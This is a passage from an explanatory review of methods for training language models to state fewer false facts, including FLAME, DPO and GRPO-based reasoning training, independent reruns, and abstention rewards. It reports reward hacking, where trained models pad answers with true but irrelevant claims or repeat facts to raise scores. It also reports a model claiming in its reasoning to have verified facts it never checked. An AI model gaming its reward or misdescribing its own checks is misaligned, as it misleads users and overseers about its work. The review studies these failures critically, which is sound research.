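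Yet Lin and colleagues gained only 3.7 points over SFT when they used almost the same recipe in their pilot, also on Llama 2 7B. This is probably mainly because Tian and colleagues trained and tested on well-known figures, whereas the pilot included many obscure ones. DPO can only favour the better of the answers a model already generates, so the model has something to learn when some of its ten biographies of a person are much more accurate than others. That happens when it has learned a lot about the person, but if it has learned almost nothing, all ten will be mostly invented.

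Tian and colleagues' results also suggest that training text needs to stay within what the model knows, and that it matters less which model wrote it. They describe their training answers as samples from Llama 1 7B, even though they also trained Llama 2 on them. Llama 1 7B is an older model of the same size, so it is unlikely to know much that Llama 2 doesn't.

The narrow training had side effects. GPT-4 judged the trained Llama 2 model's answers less conversational than the SFT model's in 66% of cases, though on only 32 questions. Some of the biographies listed accurate facts in no natural order. Lin and colleagues' own models became less helpful when trained only for factuality. They compare Tian and colleagues' method to this training, but did not test Tian and colleagues' models directly. A milder use of the method was to apply it to Llama 2 7B Chat, already a working chatbot. Training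 guided by FActScore raised the share of correct facts in its biographies from 74.8% to 83.1%, and the model stated almost as many facts as before.

### Less detail about obscure people

Lin and colleagues say that FLAME reduces errors about little-known subjects by giving less detail. Their evidence is thin, because they show only a few examples and don't break the scores down by how well known each person is. In one example, about the actress Marianne McAndrew, the standard model wrote ten numbered points with many errors. FLAME's version was somewhat shorter but still dated the film *Hello, Dolly!* to 1964 instead of 1969.

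Kang and colleagues give better evidence that training can produce this behaviour, which they measured at different levels of familiarity. They trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +2 for each correct fact and −3 for each wrong one. A claim therefore raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. FActScore was too slow to score every answer during training, so they trained a second model to predict the reward.

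That predictor can also misjudge unfamiliar claims. When Kang and colleagues trained it on texts by GPT-3.5, it overestimated the reward for biographies of obscure people, because its training data gave high scores to facts it couldn't evaluate. They therefore trained another predictor on texts by Llama 2 7B itself. Llama's claims about unfamiliar people were mostly wrong, so the new predictor learned to give such claims low scores. The share of correct facts in biographies was 47% after SFT, 53% with the first predictor and 64% with the second. The most accurate model made fewer false claims than the SFT model at every level of familiarity, and at least as many true ones. For the most obscure subjects, it tended to give short, general answers.

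## How was a model trained to reason for factuality?

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues first tested existing reasoning models on long-form questions and found them less accurate than their non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 had a factual precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B had 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers then trained a small Llama model specifically to reason about facts. Its precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and it also stated more supported facts. Part of this large improvement probably comes from the model making safer, more general statements.

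### Why reasoning models did worse

| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4 | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3 | 27.3 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0 | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7 | 27.0 | 55.0 |

These are averages over six sets of questions, and the reasoning models had lower precision on every set, by 7.5 to 16.9 points. Four are the sets FAIR had used to retest chain-of-verification, and the other two are harder. FactBench-Hard has 532 questions from chatbot users, selected because models tended to hallucinate when answering them. Factory-Hard has difficult questions that people have vetted, and leading models reach only about 40% precision on it.

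QwQ-32B made more supported claims than its counterpart, but also many more unsupported ones. DeepSeek-R1 had lower precision than DeepSeek-V3 and also made fewer supported claims. GPT-4o, the judge, still preferred both reasoning models' answers.

Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, which rewards correct solutions but not factual accuracy elsewhere. That is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because the two models in each pair also differ in other parts of their training.

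### From 7,000 questions to a reasoning model

The researchers started with Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model with no reasoning training, rather than trying to repair DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B. They used three stages of training to teach it to reason.

1. **Write the questions.** Another model, Llama 4, produced 7,000 questions that call for factual answers.
2. **Teach the format.** SFT on 3,000 of the questions taught the model to write a chain of thought before its answer.
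3. **Reward accurate answers.** Online reinforcement learning on the other 4,000 questions scored the model's new answers and made the better ones more likely.

FLAME had picked out factual requests from an existing collection. Chen and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a large set of real conversations with chatbots, but the model that did the sorting let through many poor questions. They then had Llama 4 write new ones. Its prompt included four examples from WildChat, to show what people actually ask, and two from a part of LongFact not used for testing, to show what a factual question looks like. The new questions include "Why do some materials conduct electricity better than others?" and one about a beekeeper's typical day.

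For the second stage, the researchers wrote two sample answers by hand, about the Haymarket Riot and the Pech Merle cave in France. Each begins with a chain of thought for recalling facts, double-checking names, dates and numbers, and dropping whatever remains doubtful. The cave example lists several possible names for the teenagers who discovered the cave, then leaves them out of the answer. With both samples in its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten answers to each question, and the researchers trained it on the one with the highest precision. As in FLAME, the model therefore learned from its own text rather than from facts that might be new to it.

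The cave example also contains the kind of error that the reasoning is supposed to prevent. The model writes in its reasoning that Pech Merle "might be included" in a UNESCO listing, but then states as fact in its answer that the cave belongs to the listing for the Vézère valley, which is in a neighbouring part of France.

Online reinforcement learning could produce the right format without SFT, but Chen and colleagues found that SFT made training more stable and improved the answers. In their DPO experiments, models that skipped SFT often failed to follow the format.

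### What the reward measures

The third stage needs a single number for each answer, and the researchers used

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

- F is the number of claims in the answer that VeriScore finds support for.
- T is the total number of claims.
- W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 if it doesn't.
- λ and μ are weights for detail and relevance.

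An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. VeriScore checks only the final answer, so false claims in the chain of thought don't directly lower the reward. The model can include a doubtful date in its reasoning and then leave it out of the answer.

An answer with 25 claims, 20 of them supported, has a precision of 80% and a first term of 20/26, or 0.77. An answer whose only claim is supported has a precision of 100% but a first term of only 1/2. Chen and colleagues describe the +1 as a way to avoid dividing by zero, but it already penalises very short answers. The table gives the reward without the relevance term, using natural logarithms.

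| Answer | Precision | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim, supported | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 4 claims, all supported | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 25 claims, 20 supported | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1.07 |

The penalty fades quickly. Four safe claims already beat the much more informative answer in the last row unless λ is fairly large.

The formula also determines how likely a claim must be to be supported before adding it raises the expected reward. Adding a claim with probability p of being supported changes the first term on average from F/(T + 1) to (F + p)/(T + 2), which is an increase only if p is greater than F/(T + 1). For the answer with 20 supported claims out of 25, this threshold is 77%. Setting λ to 0.01 lowers it to 76%, and setting it to 0.1 lowers it to 68%. Kang and colleagues' earlier reward of +2 and −3 fixed the threshold at 60%, whereas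 here it rises as answers become more accurate. A statement that is almost certainly true is always above the threshold, even if it has little to do with the question.

The relevance term is meant to discourage such statements. The judge is the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B. In response to a single prompt, it writes its own answer to the question, then decides which of the two answers is better. It is instructed not to verify facts, because language models are unreliable at that without documents. With μ at 0.1, winning the comparison is worth as much as 2.6 extra supported claims in a 25-claim answer.

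### How the scores change the model

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Any such algorithm needs a baseline, since a reward of 0.7 may be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the reward. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question and uses their average. If N answers have rewards R₁ to R_N, the advantage of answer i is

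A_i = R_i − (R₁ + … + R_N) / N

Training makes every word fragment of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, including its chain of thought, and every fragment of one with a negative advantage less likely. Here is how four answers to one question would fare with λ at 0 and μ at 0.1, where the average reward is 0.71:

| Supported claims | Preferred by the judge | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
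| 20 of 25 | Yes | 0.87 | +0.16 |
| 24 of 40 | Yes | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| 4 of 4 | No | 0.80 | +0.09 |
| 1 of 1 | No | 0.50 | −0.21 |

The relevance term puts the detailed answer ahead of the four-claim one. But the four-claim answer still has a positive advantage, so this update would also make it more likely.

GRPO also limits each update to prevent abrupt changes. Let ρ be the probability of a word fragment under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. Training maximises the smaller of ρA and the same product with ρ held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number. Chen and colleagues made only one update per batch of answers, so ρ was still 1 when they calculated it and the limit had little effect. A separate penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference model.

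The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and averages the update over the length of the answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains why both steps distort training. Averaging over length penalizes a long bad answer less per word than a short one, so bad answers tend to get longer. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions whose answers all score almost the same.

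Chen and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that does not divide by answer length or by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Removing the second division probably matters more for facts than for mathematics. When four answers have nearly equal VeriScore results, the remaining differences may be mostly checking errors, and dividing by a small standard deviation would magnify them.

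They used four answers per question, which is few for GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs many because the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others. With four answers, if VeriScore underrates one by 0.2, the group's average falls by 0.05, and the other three each score 0.05 too high relative to it.

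### A checker fast enough for training

Online training can't continue until answers are scored, and VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues likewise report in *VeriFastScore* that such measures can take more than 100 seconds. At that two-minute rate, scoring four answers to each of 4,000 questions, or 16,000 answers, one at a time would take about 22 days.

Chen and colleagues cut the time to less than five seconds per answer, mainly by doing many steps at once. Their version sends all the sentences to the model together instead of one by one, runs the Google searches in parallel and checks the claims in batches. At five seconds each, the same 16,000 answers would take less than a day. This speed required 32 graphics processors just for checking facts, as many as the researchers used for training.

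During training, Llama 3.3 70B extracted and checked the claims. For the final tests, the researchers used VeriScore's original, smaller models. Switching models gives some protection against a model that has merely learned one checker's weaknesses, but none against weaknesses that both versions share, such as counting a repeated claim twice.

### How the model exploited the reward

In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" Wildes was the lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation from the United States. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were "not readily available", and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

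This is reward hacking. Chen and colleagues measured it by training models with different parts of the reward switched off. The figures are averages over the six test sets, and the win rates are against the starting model.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
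| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The model trained with a reward for precision and detail, but not relevance, had the best factual scores and the worst win rate. Its precision reached 74.5%, with 38 supported claims per answer, but GPT-4o preferred the starting model's answers 63% of the time. The researchers found that the trained model had added general statements that were true but less pertinent.

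The researchers call it counterintuitive that adding the detail term also raised precision. The threshold for adding a claim may explain this. A general truth about immigration law is more likely to be supported than the average claim in the answer, so adding it improves both precision and detail. The two goals conflict only when the extra claims have to be about the question.

In studies of other methods, training for precision has often made answers shorter. Here, the model trained only for precision still made about 40 claims per answer, compared with 46 for the starting model, and more of them were supported. It was evidently easier to raise the score by padding answers than by shortening them.

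Adding the relevance term to the precision-only reward raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by less than two points. The term worked less well when the reward for detail was strong. With λ at 0.1, the model made 88% more supported claims than the starting model, but its win rate fell to 45.7%.

The paper presents a reward with three parts, but the researchers chose the version with λ set to 0 as their main model, which removes the detail term. They consider a λ of 0.01 equally reasonable for people who want more detail. The difference in win rate between the two models (54.4% against 51.8%) is too small to mean much, since chance alone could move either average by more than two points.

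### What the trained model gained

| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| SFT | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| SFT and DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| SFT and GRPO | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

The trained model made about half as many unsupported claims per answer as the starting model (10.8 versus 22.1) and 23% more supported ones. The 23% may be slightly too high, because the starting model's results on the six sets average 24.1 supported claims, not the 23.5 in the paper, which would make the gain about 20%.

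SFT alone raised precision by 11 points, but the answers lost a quarter of their supported claims. Both DPO and GRPO recovered that detail and added another 12 points of precision. For DPO, the researchers again had the starting model write ten answers to each question and paired a more accurate answer with a less accurate one. The two had to differ by more than 10 percentage points in precision and by no more than about 10% in length. Without the length limit, the more accurate answer would usually be the shorter one, and the model could learn to prefer short answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tests a different reward but uses a similar limit for its DPO baseline.

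The DPO and GRPO models had practically the same precision. Online training with GRPO mostly added helpfulness and detail. The GRPO model made three more supported claims per answer than the DPO model, and its win rate was almost 17 points higher.

Even that comparison overstates the benefit of online training, because the researchers chose the DPO pairs for precision alone, while the main GRPO model also had a reward for relevance. The GRPO model trained only for precision is a fairer match for DPO, and its win rate was 43.5%. By this estimate, online training accounts for about six points of the gap in win rate and the relevance reward for the other 11. DPO might have done much better with pairs that also took relevance into account. FLAME had combined factuality pairs with helpfulness pairs, and its win rate stayed at about 50%.

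Online training can correct faults that appear only during training, which DPO pairs written in advance can't show, however good they are. If a model begins to pad its answers, the judge scores some of those padded answers next, and the reward can correct the habit. *DeepSeekMath* found a similar pattern in mathematics, where training on fresh answers worked about as well as training on old ones at first, but better later on.

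### Where the gains came from

The results for each set show that the improvement was uneven.

| Questions | Precision, before | Precision, after | Supported, before | Supported, after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0 | 79.4 | 36.8 | 37.2 | 65.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3 | 70.3 | 30.7 | 30.8 | 51.3 |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 | 79.7 | 30.7 | 36.9 | 50.4 |
| Biography | 25.9 | 47.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 59.8 |
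| Factory-Hard | 22.2 | 54.8 | 7.8 | 20.2 | 47.1 |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3 | 77.1 | 28.3 | 34.3 | 52.8 |

Precision rose by at least 19 points on every set, far more than noise in VeriScore could explain. The gain was smallest on LongFact, which supplied some of the examples for the training questions, so the improvement did not come merely from training on similar questions.

The largest gain, on Factory-Hard, is the hardest to take at face value. Precision rose by 33 points and the number of supported claims more than doubled. DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 80 times as many parameters, reached only 22.3% precision and 10.9 supported claims on the same questions. Training on its own answers to a few thousand questions can't have taught an 8B model much about difficult subjects, so it must have been making different claims, many of them probably general ones that are easy to support with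 a web search.

The win rates fit this explanation. Factory-Hard is the only set on which GPT-4o preferred the starting model's answers to the trained model's. The DPO model's precision rose by nearly the same amount on that set, to 50.9%, and it lost 70% of its comparisons. Factory-Hard also accounts for about 40% of the overall increase in supported claims, which hardly increased on LongFact and FAVA.

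Amatya and colleagues' check on irrelevant claims would be a useful test here. Even if it lowered the trained model's score by 15 points, the largest correction they found, a real gain would remain. The starting model would probably lose some points too.

The paper's example answers to the question "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" show both the benefit and the padding. The starting model names a founder and an exact founding date, both wrong, says that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine worked at the hospital as a psychiatrist, and invents a figure for annual visits. The trained model leaves out the founder, says that the hospital began as an almshouse in 1736, and calls the emergency department one of the busiest in the city instead of giving a figure. In this example, the trained model does "naturally refrain from making unsupported claims", as Chen and colleagues wanted.

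But the trained model's answer also gives the address and the founding date twice each, and VeriScore can count each repetition as another supported claim. Much of the remaining text is vague praise, such as the hospital's "critical role in urgent care". The researchers cite insulin coma therapy as an example of knowledge that training brought out of the model. They say it was first used at Bellevue, but the psychiatrist Manfred Sakel had already developed it in Europe. Removing invented details still helps readers, who have no way to tell them from true ones. But it doesn't add to the model's knowledge, though a rise in supported claims can give that impression.

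### Did the model learn to check itself?

The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B label the reasoning strategies in the model's chains of thought for 3,920 training questions. Common strategies included synthesis, summarisation, explanation, definition and comparison. The researchers contrast this with *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025), which labelled a dataset of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in much the same way and found that frequent strategies included self-verification, exploration, calculation and backtracking.

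The trained model seems to rely less on explicit checking than DeepSeek-R1 does, and more on collecting and organising information from its training. The comparison is loose because the two models were given different questions. A question about why some materials conduct electricity calls for explanation and definition, however the model was trained. Chen and colleagues also don't report which strategies the SFT model used, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning changed the strategies or the model already used them beforehand.

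When the trained model does check something, it does everything in one continuous text, where each statement can influence the next, as in the joint variant of chain-of-verification. Factored verification uses separate prompts instead. The trained model makes only one model call, so it takes much less compute to use.

Some of the checks the model describes never take place. In the Bellevue example, it writes that it will verify the hospital's history, then states the founding date for the first time. After giving the address, it adds, "This information should be correct, as I've verified it before." It had no documents and had not verified anything. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* likewise found that self-reflection in a mathematical reasoning model was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy, so phrases like "let me check" are poor evidence that a check took place.

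More of the benefit probably comes from selecting which facts to include. The chain of thought lets the model list possible facts before it answers, and the reward encourages it to keep those that are likely to be true. The sample answers used for SFT demonstrate this, and the Bellevue answer fits the pattern by leaving out details that the starting model invented.

The chains of thought and the answers grew longer early in training, then levelled off. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model first learned to give more detail and then refined its reasoning. They had removed the length averaging that weakens the penalty on long bad answers, so the resulting bias toward length probably did not cause the growth.

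These results don't establish that the reasoning was necessary, because the experiments include no model trained with the same reward to answer without a chain of thought. FLAME and the Stanford method it built on had improved accuracy without any reasoning, so some of the 23-point gain might have come from the reward alone. The researchers did ask Llama 3.1 70B to rate how much the chains of thought helped, on a scale from 0 to 10. It gave the vast majority a 9 and the rest an 8, and the researchers sensibly left the ratings out of their main analysis.

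### One small model and no human check

Every trained model in the paper is a version of Llama 3.1 8B, and larger models may have less to gain. Results from outside Meta suggest that the effect depends on the model. As a baseline, *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng et al., 2026) trained models with the same type of reward. VeriScore F1 rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed for Qwen3 4B and 8B.

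Language models also supplied all the scores. VeriScore measured factual accuracy in training and testing, and GPT-4o judged helpfulness without checking facts. No person read a sample of the final answers to confirm that they had fewer errors or that the extra claims were relevant. A human check like the one that confirmed Tian and colleagues' gain would be even more useful here, because online training gives a model many more chances to find weaknesses in its checker.

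Chen and colleagues conclude from the win rate that the model's general ability to follow instructions did not suffer, but they measured the win rate only on the six sets of factual questions. They report no comparison on general requests, which FLAME used for its win rate, and no results for mathematics or programming. The training could therefore have made the model worse at writing stories or code without affecting its scores.

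## Do other factuality training methods show similar gains?

Most of the methods that other groups have tried also made models state fewer false facts. Those successes show that training of this kind can work, but they don't test FAIR's own results. The only team to test those directly, by rerunning FAIR's recipes, got much smaller gains than FAIR had published.

### Rerunning FAIR's recipes

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues became the first to independently rerun FLAME and the reasoning recipe. FAIR had not released FLAME's code, training answers or scoring models, so Amatya's team rebuilt them from the paper and trained four versions of Llama 2 70B. The table compares their results with those of Lin and colleagues. Win rates are against the model trained with standard SFT and DPO.

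| Model | Biography FActScore, published | Rerun | Win rate, published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 44.7 | 53.9 | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Standard SFT and DPO | 42.3 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| FLAME SFT | 49.5 | 54.6 | 29.1 | 19.3 |
| FLAME SFT and DPO | 47.9 | 54.2 | 51.2 | 37.7 |

Amatya and colleagues count the accuracy gain as reproduced because FLAME scored higher than in the original paper. That is generous, since the standard model's score rose even more. FLAME's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6 on biographies and from 7.1 to 2.5 on AlpacaFact, and the remaining leads are small enough that they could be noise. On FAVA, FLAME ended up slightly behind.

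The claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness failed more clearly in the rerun, with a win rate of 37.7%. FLAME's SFT model already did worse than the standard one before DPO (19.3% against 26.1%). The original SFT data included examples of grading answers, which the rerun left out of FLAME's version. This omission might have contributed, but the rerun also used a newer judge and trained each model only once, so the cause is unknown.

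FAIR had released the SFT examples for the reasoning recipe, and the researchers recovered 3,706 of the 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning. But they had a few graphics processors, while FAIR had 40. They made 400 updates, 11% of the published number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

| Questions | Precision, published | Precision, rerun | Supported claims, published | Supported claims, rerun |
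|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 → 79.7 | 61.9 → 64.7 | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

The average reward rose only slightly during the run, from 0.704 in the first 80 updates to 0.718 in the last 80, so this rerun gives little evidence of what full-length training would do.

The SFT results are a bigger problem for FAIR's account. FAIR reported that SFT alone raised precision by an average of 11 points across six sets of questions. Using the same examples, Amatya and colleagues found almost no change on biographies (35.1% before, 35.3% after) or AlpacaFact (61.8% before, 61.6% after). The small number of reinforcement learning updates can't explain this, because SFT comes first.

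They also tested short questions, which FAIR had not. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the untrained model declined to answer 81% of the time and the trained model 41%. The trained model got slightly more questions right (5.2% against 3.4%), but its accuracy on the questions it attempted was half that of the untrained model. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 42% to 23%. Nearly all of this change was already present after SFT. Training on long factual answers may have taught the model to answer when it should have declined.

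The padding that FAIR had noticed appeared again. After a first run without the relevance term, the model wrote that it knew nothing about the garden designer Diego Suarez, then described what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 for factuality. Adding the relevance term made no measurable difference in such a short run. But the training probably didn't cause the padding, because 36% of this model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for the models that wrote at length.

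Amatya and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with both recipes and three others, and found no substantial gain from any of them. This was a poor test of FLAME because the SFT answers came from Llama 2 70B, whereas FLAME depends on training a model on its own text to avoid introducing unfamiliar facts.

### FAIR's reward on other models

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives stronger support to FAIR's reasoning work, though it reimplements the reward rather than rerunning FAIR's training recipe. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI trained Qwen3 8B and 4B, which were already reasoning models, with VeriScore as the reward. The 8B model's precision rose from 23.8% to 48.3% on biographies and from 52.4% to 70.5% on WildHallucinations, another long-form test. Its average gain of 21 points is close to the 23 points FAIR reported for Llama. The 4B model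 gained 19 points.

Luo and colleagues had found almost no change in VeriScore F1 when they trained Qwen3 with the same type of reward. The two findings may be compatible, since F1 can stay level if a model becomes more precise but less detailed.

The Washington team also ran the general tests missing from FAIR's paper. Scores in mathematics and programming changed by less than two points. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests, the 8B model fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The researchers attribute the drop to reward hacking, in which the model earns reward by giving true but superficial statements.

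That loss suggests a risk in using VeriScore as a reward, but it isn't a fair test of FAIR's final version. The baseline appears from its description to have rewarded only factual support, and FAIR's model also lost most of its comparisons until the relevance term was added. It is also a little unclear how the baseline was handled, because the researchers say they stopped training when any general test fell by more than 10%, yet AlpacaEval fell by 23%.

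### Rewarding only answers without errors

The same team's own method replaces the continuous score with a reward of 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Precision on biographies reached 54.2% for the 8B model, and its AlpacaEval score hardly changed (53.9). The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly everything the model dropped was wrong.

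Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter reward, and their model's answers lost more detail. (This Wang is not the lead author of the self-endorsement study.) The team, from Peking University and the electronics company Xiaomi, gave an answer 1 point only if the evidence supported every claim, and deducted up to 0.2 each for bad formatting and for saying too little.

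The researchers made long-form questions from a set of quiz questions. For example, "Who won the 2008 Men's Singles Final at Wimbledon?" might become a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain his nickname. They chose questions that the model answered correctly in some, but not all, of eight attempts, so that it had something to learn. Training also included short questions, unanswerable questions, and questions about supplied documents.

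The table gives results for the version that also checked a summary of the model's reasoning. The counts of right and wrong claims come from multiplying the share of correct claims by the average number of claims.

| Model and questions | Share correct | Right claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, biographies | 28.7 → 75.7 | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, LongFact | 89.9 → 97.3 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
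| MiMo 7B, biographies | 19.1 → 27.2 | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| MiMo 7B, LongFact | 84.7 → 91.2 | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |

This trade-off is good on biographies, but on LongFact, where the models were already fairly accurate, Qwen3 4B lost six correct claims to remove two wrong ones. Responses got shorter partly because the trained Qwen3 models declined about 30% of the biography requests. With only 100 questions in each set, the smaller differences are uncertain.

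Wang and colleagues tried two ways to restore detail. One rewarded answers judged more informative than the original model's, but it did not increase the number of claims. They suspect the judge kept choosing the shorter answer because the original model's answer contained errors. The other rewarded answers for matching the original's number of claims. It produced more claims but gave the lowest accuracy of the options they compared.

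Two differences may explain why the Washington team's binary reward preserved more. It penalises only contradictions, so a true claim that the documents don't mention doesn't reduce the reward, whereas under the stricter rule one such claim can reduce it to zero. The Washington team also kept a penalty for drifting from the original model, which the Peking and Xiaomi team removed. The Washington team found that answers became very short when this penalty was too weak.

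Their effects on reasoning were mixed. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, MiMo improved from 49.2% to 65.0% on the 2024 problems and from 39.2% to 52.5% on the 2025 problems. Qwen3 4B stayed at 62.5% on the 2024 problems and fell from 50.0% to 47.5% on the 2025 problems. The training included mathematics problems, so MiMo's improvement doesn't show that learning to be factual helps with mathematics.

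### Baidu's checklist

A model can't easily shorten its way to a high score if the reward notices what it leaves out. That is the idea behind a method from the Chinese search company Baidu. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, prepare the reward before training:

1. The pretrained model writes eight answers to each question.
2. One model splits them into claims, and another checks each claim against a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia.
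3. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, become a checklist of about 11 facts.
4. The supported and refuted claims also train a "truthfulness model", which estimates without documents how likely a claim is to be true.

The checklist therefore contains only facts that the model has already shown it can produce. During reinforcement learning, let C be the number of checklist facts that an answer states correctly, X the number it contradicts and M the number it omits. The main part of the reward is

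¼ × C / (C + X + M) + ¼ × C / (C + X) + ½ × T

where T is the truthfulness model's average score for all the claims in the answer. Smaller terms cover format, length and general quality. An answer that gets six of 11 facts right, contradicts one and omits four, with T at 0.7, earns 0.70. Stating one of the omitted facts correctly would add about 0.03, even if T stayed the same.

Scoring an answer requires no live search, so it takes about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for VeriScore on the same equipment. The preparation takes 20 hours, but later runs can reuse it.

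The Baidu researchers also used chain-of-verification as a baseline on pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with ten examples in the prompt. This setup is closer to FAIR's original Llama 65B experiment than the tests on chat models were. FActScore rose from 36.6 to 40.1 for the 7B model and from 40.0 to 45.9 for the 32B model, but fell from 46.8 to 46.0 for the 14B model. On LongFact, precision barely changed and recall fell by about 30% to 40% at every size. These results give some support to the idea that the method suits pretrained models better, but the gains are well below FAIR's.

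The table shows the 14B model for Baidu's own method. Recall uses a K of 64 supported claims. Each win rate is against the untrained model above it.

| Model | FActScore | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, pretrained | 46.8 | 68.5 | 61.4 | – |
| FActScore as reward | 54.8 | 69.0 | 63.4 | 54.7 |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 67.2 | 72.9 | 95.0 |
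| Truthfulness model only | 69.6 | 79.3 | 63.3 | 36.8 |
| Checklist and truthfulness model | 61.2 | 70.4 | 77.6 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 61.1 | 78.8 | 41.2 | – |
| Instruct, checklist and truthfulness model | 65.0 | 80.8 | 68.6 | 97.6 |

The combined reward raised both precision and detail, as FAIR's had, but on LongFact it mostly added detail. For the Instruct model, which could already follow instructions, recall rose from 41% to 69%, which implies an increase from roughly 26 to 44 supported claims per answer. Precision was about 80% both times, so unsupported claims would have risen from about seven to ten. The answers became more informative, but each one probably contained more errors.

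The very high win rates are weak evidence of accuracy. The checklist alone won 95% of comparisons while precision fell, so the judge, GPT-4.1, apparently chose the more detailed answer. The truthfulness model alone gave the best precision but lost most of its comparisons.

Some of the paper's F1 scores also can't be right as defined. F1 can't exceed the ordinary average of precision and recall, either for one answer or when averaged over many. On a set of Wikipedia questions, one trained model has a precision of 0.597 and a recall of 0.663, which average 0.630, but an F1 of 0.651. The researchers may have left some answers out of one calculation but not the others. Precision and recall are safer to rely on here, although the reward and most of the tests used the same copy of Wikipedia, which may inflate them too.

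### Rewarding "I don't know"

Most of these methods try to improve long answers, but *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to decide whether to answer at all. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were trained on short factual questions, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The paper comes mainly from Meta Reality Labs, the company's virtual-reality and devices division, and its authors include Wen-tau Yih of FAIR.

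If the model has a probability p of being right, its average reward for answering is 2p − 1. If the reward for abstaining is a, answering has the higher average reward when p is above (1 + a)/2. The researchers varied a and tested Llama on the CRAG benchmark with retrieved documents in the prompt. The training questions also came from CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer if p is above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
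|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The model behaved much as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but their main measure is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so an abstention also counts as 0 there. If an abstention were worth half a correct answer, the +0.5 version would score highest. The right reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

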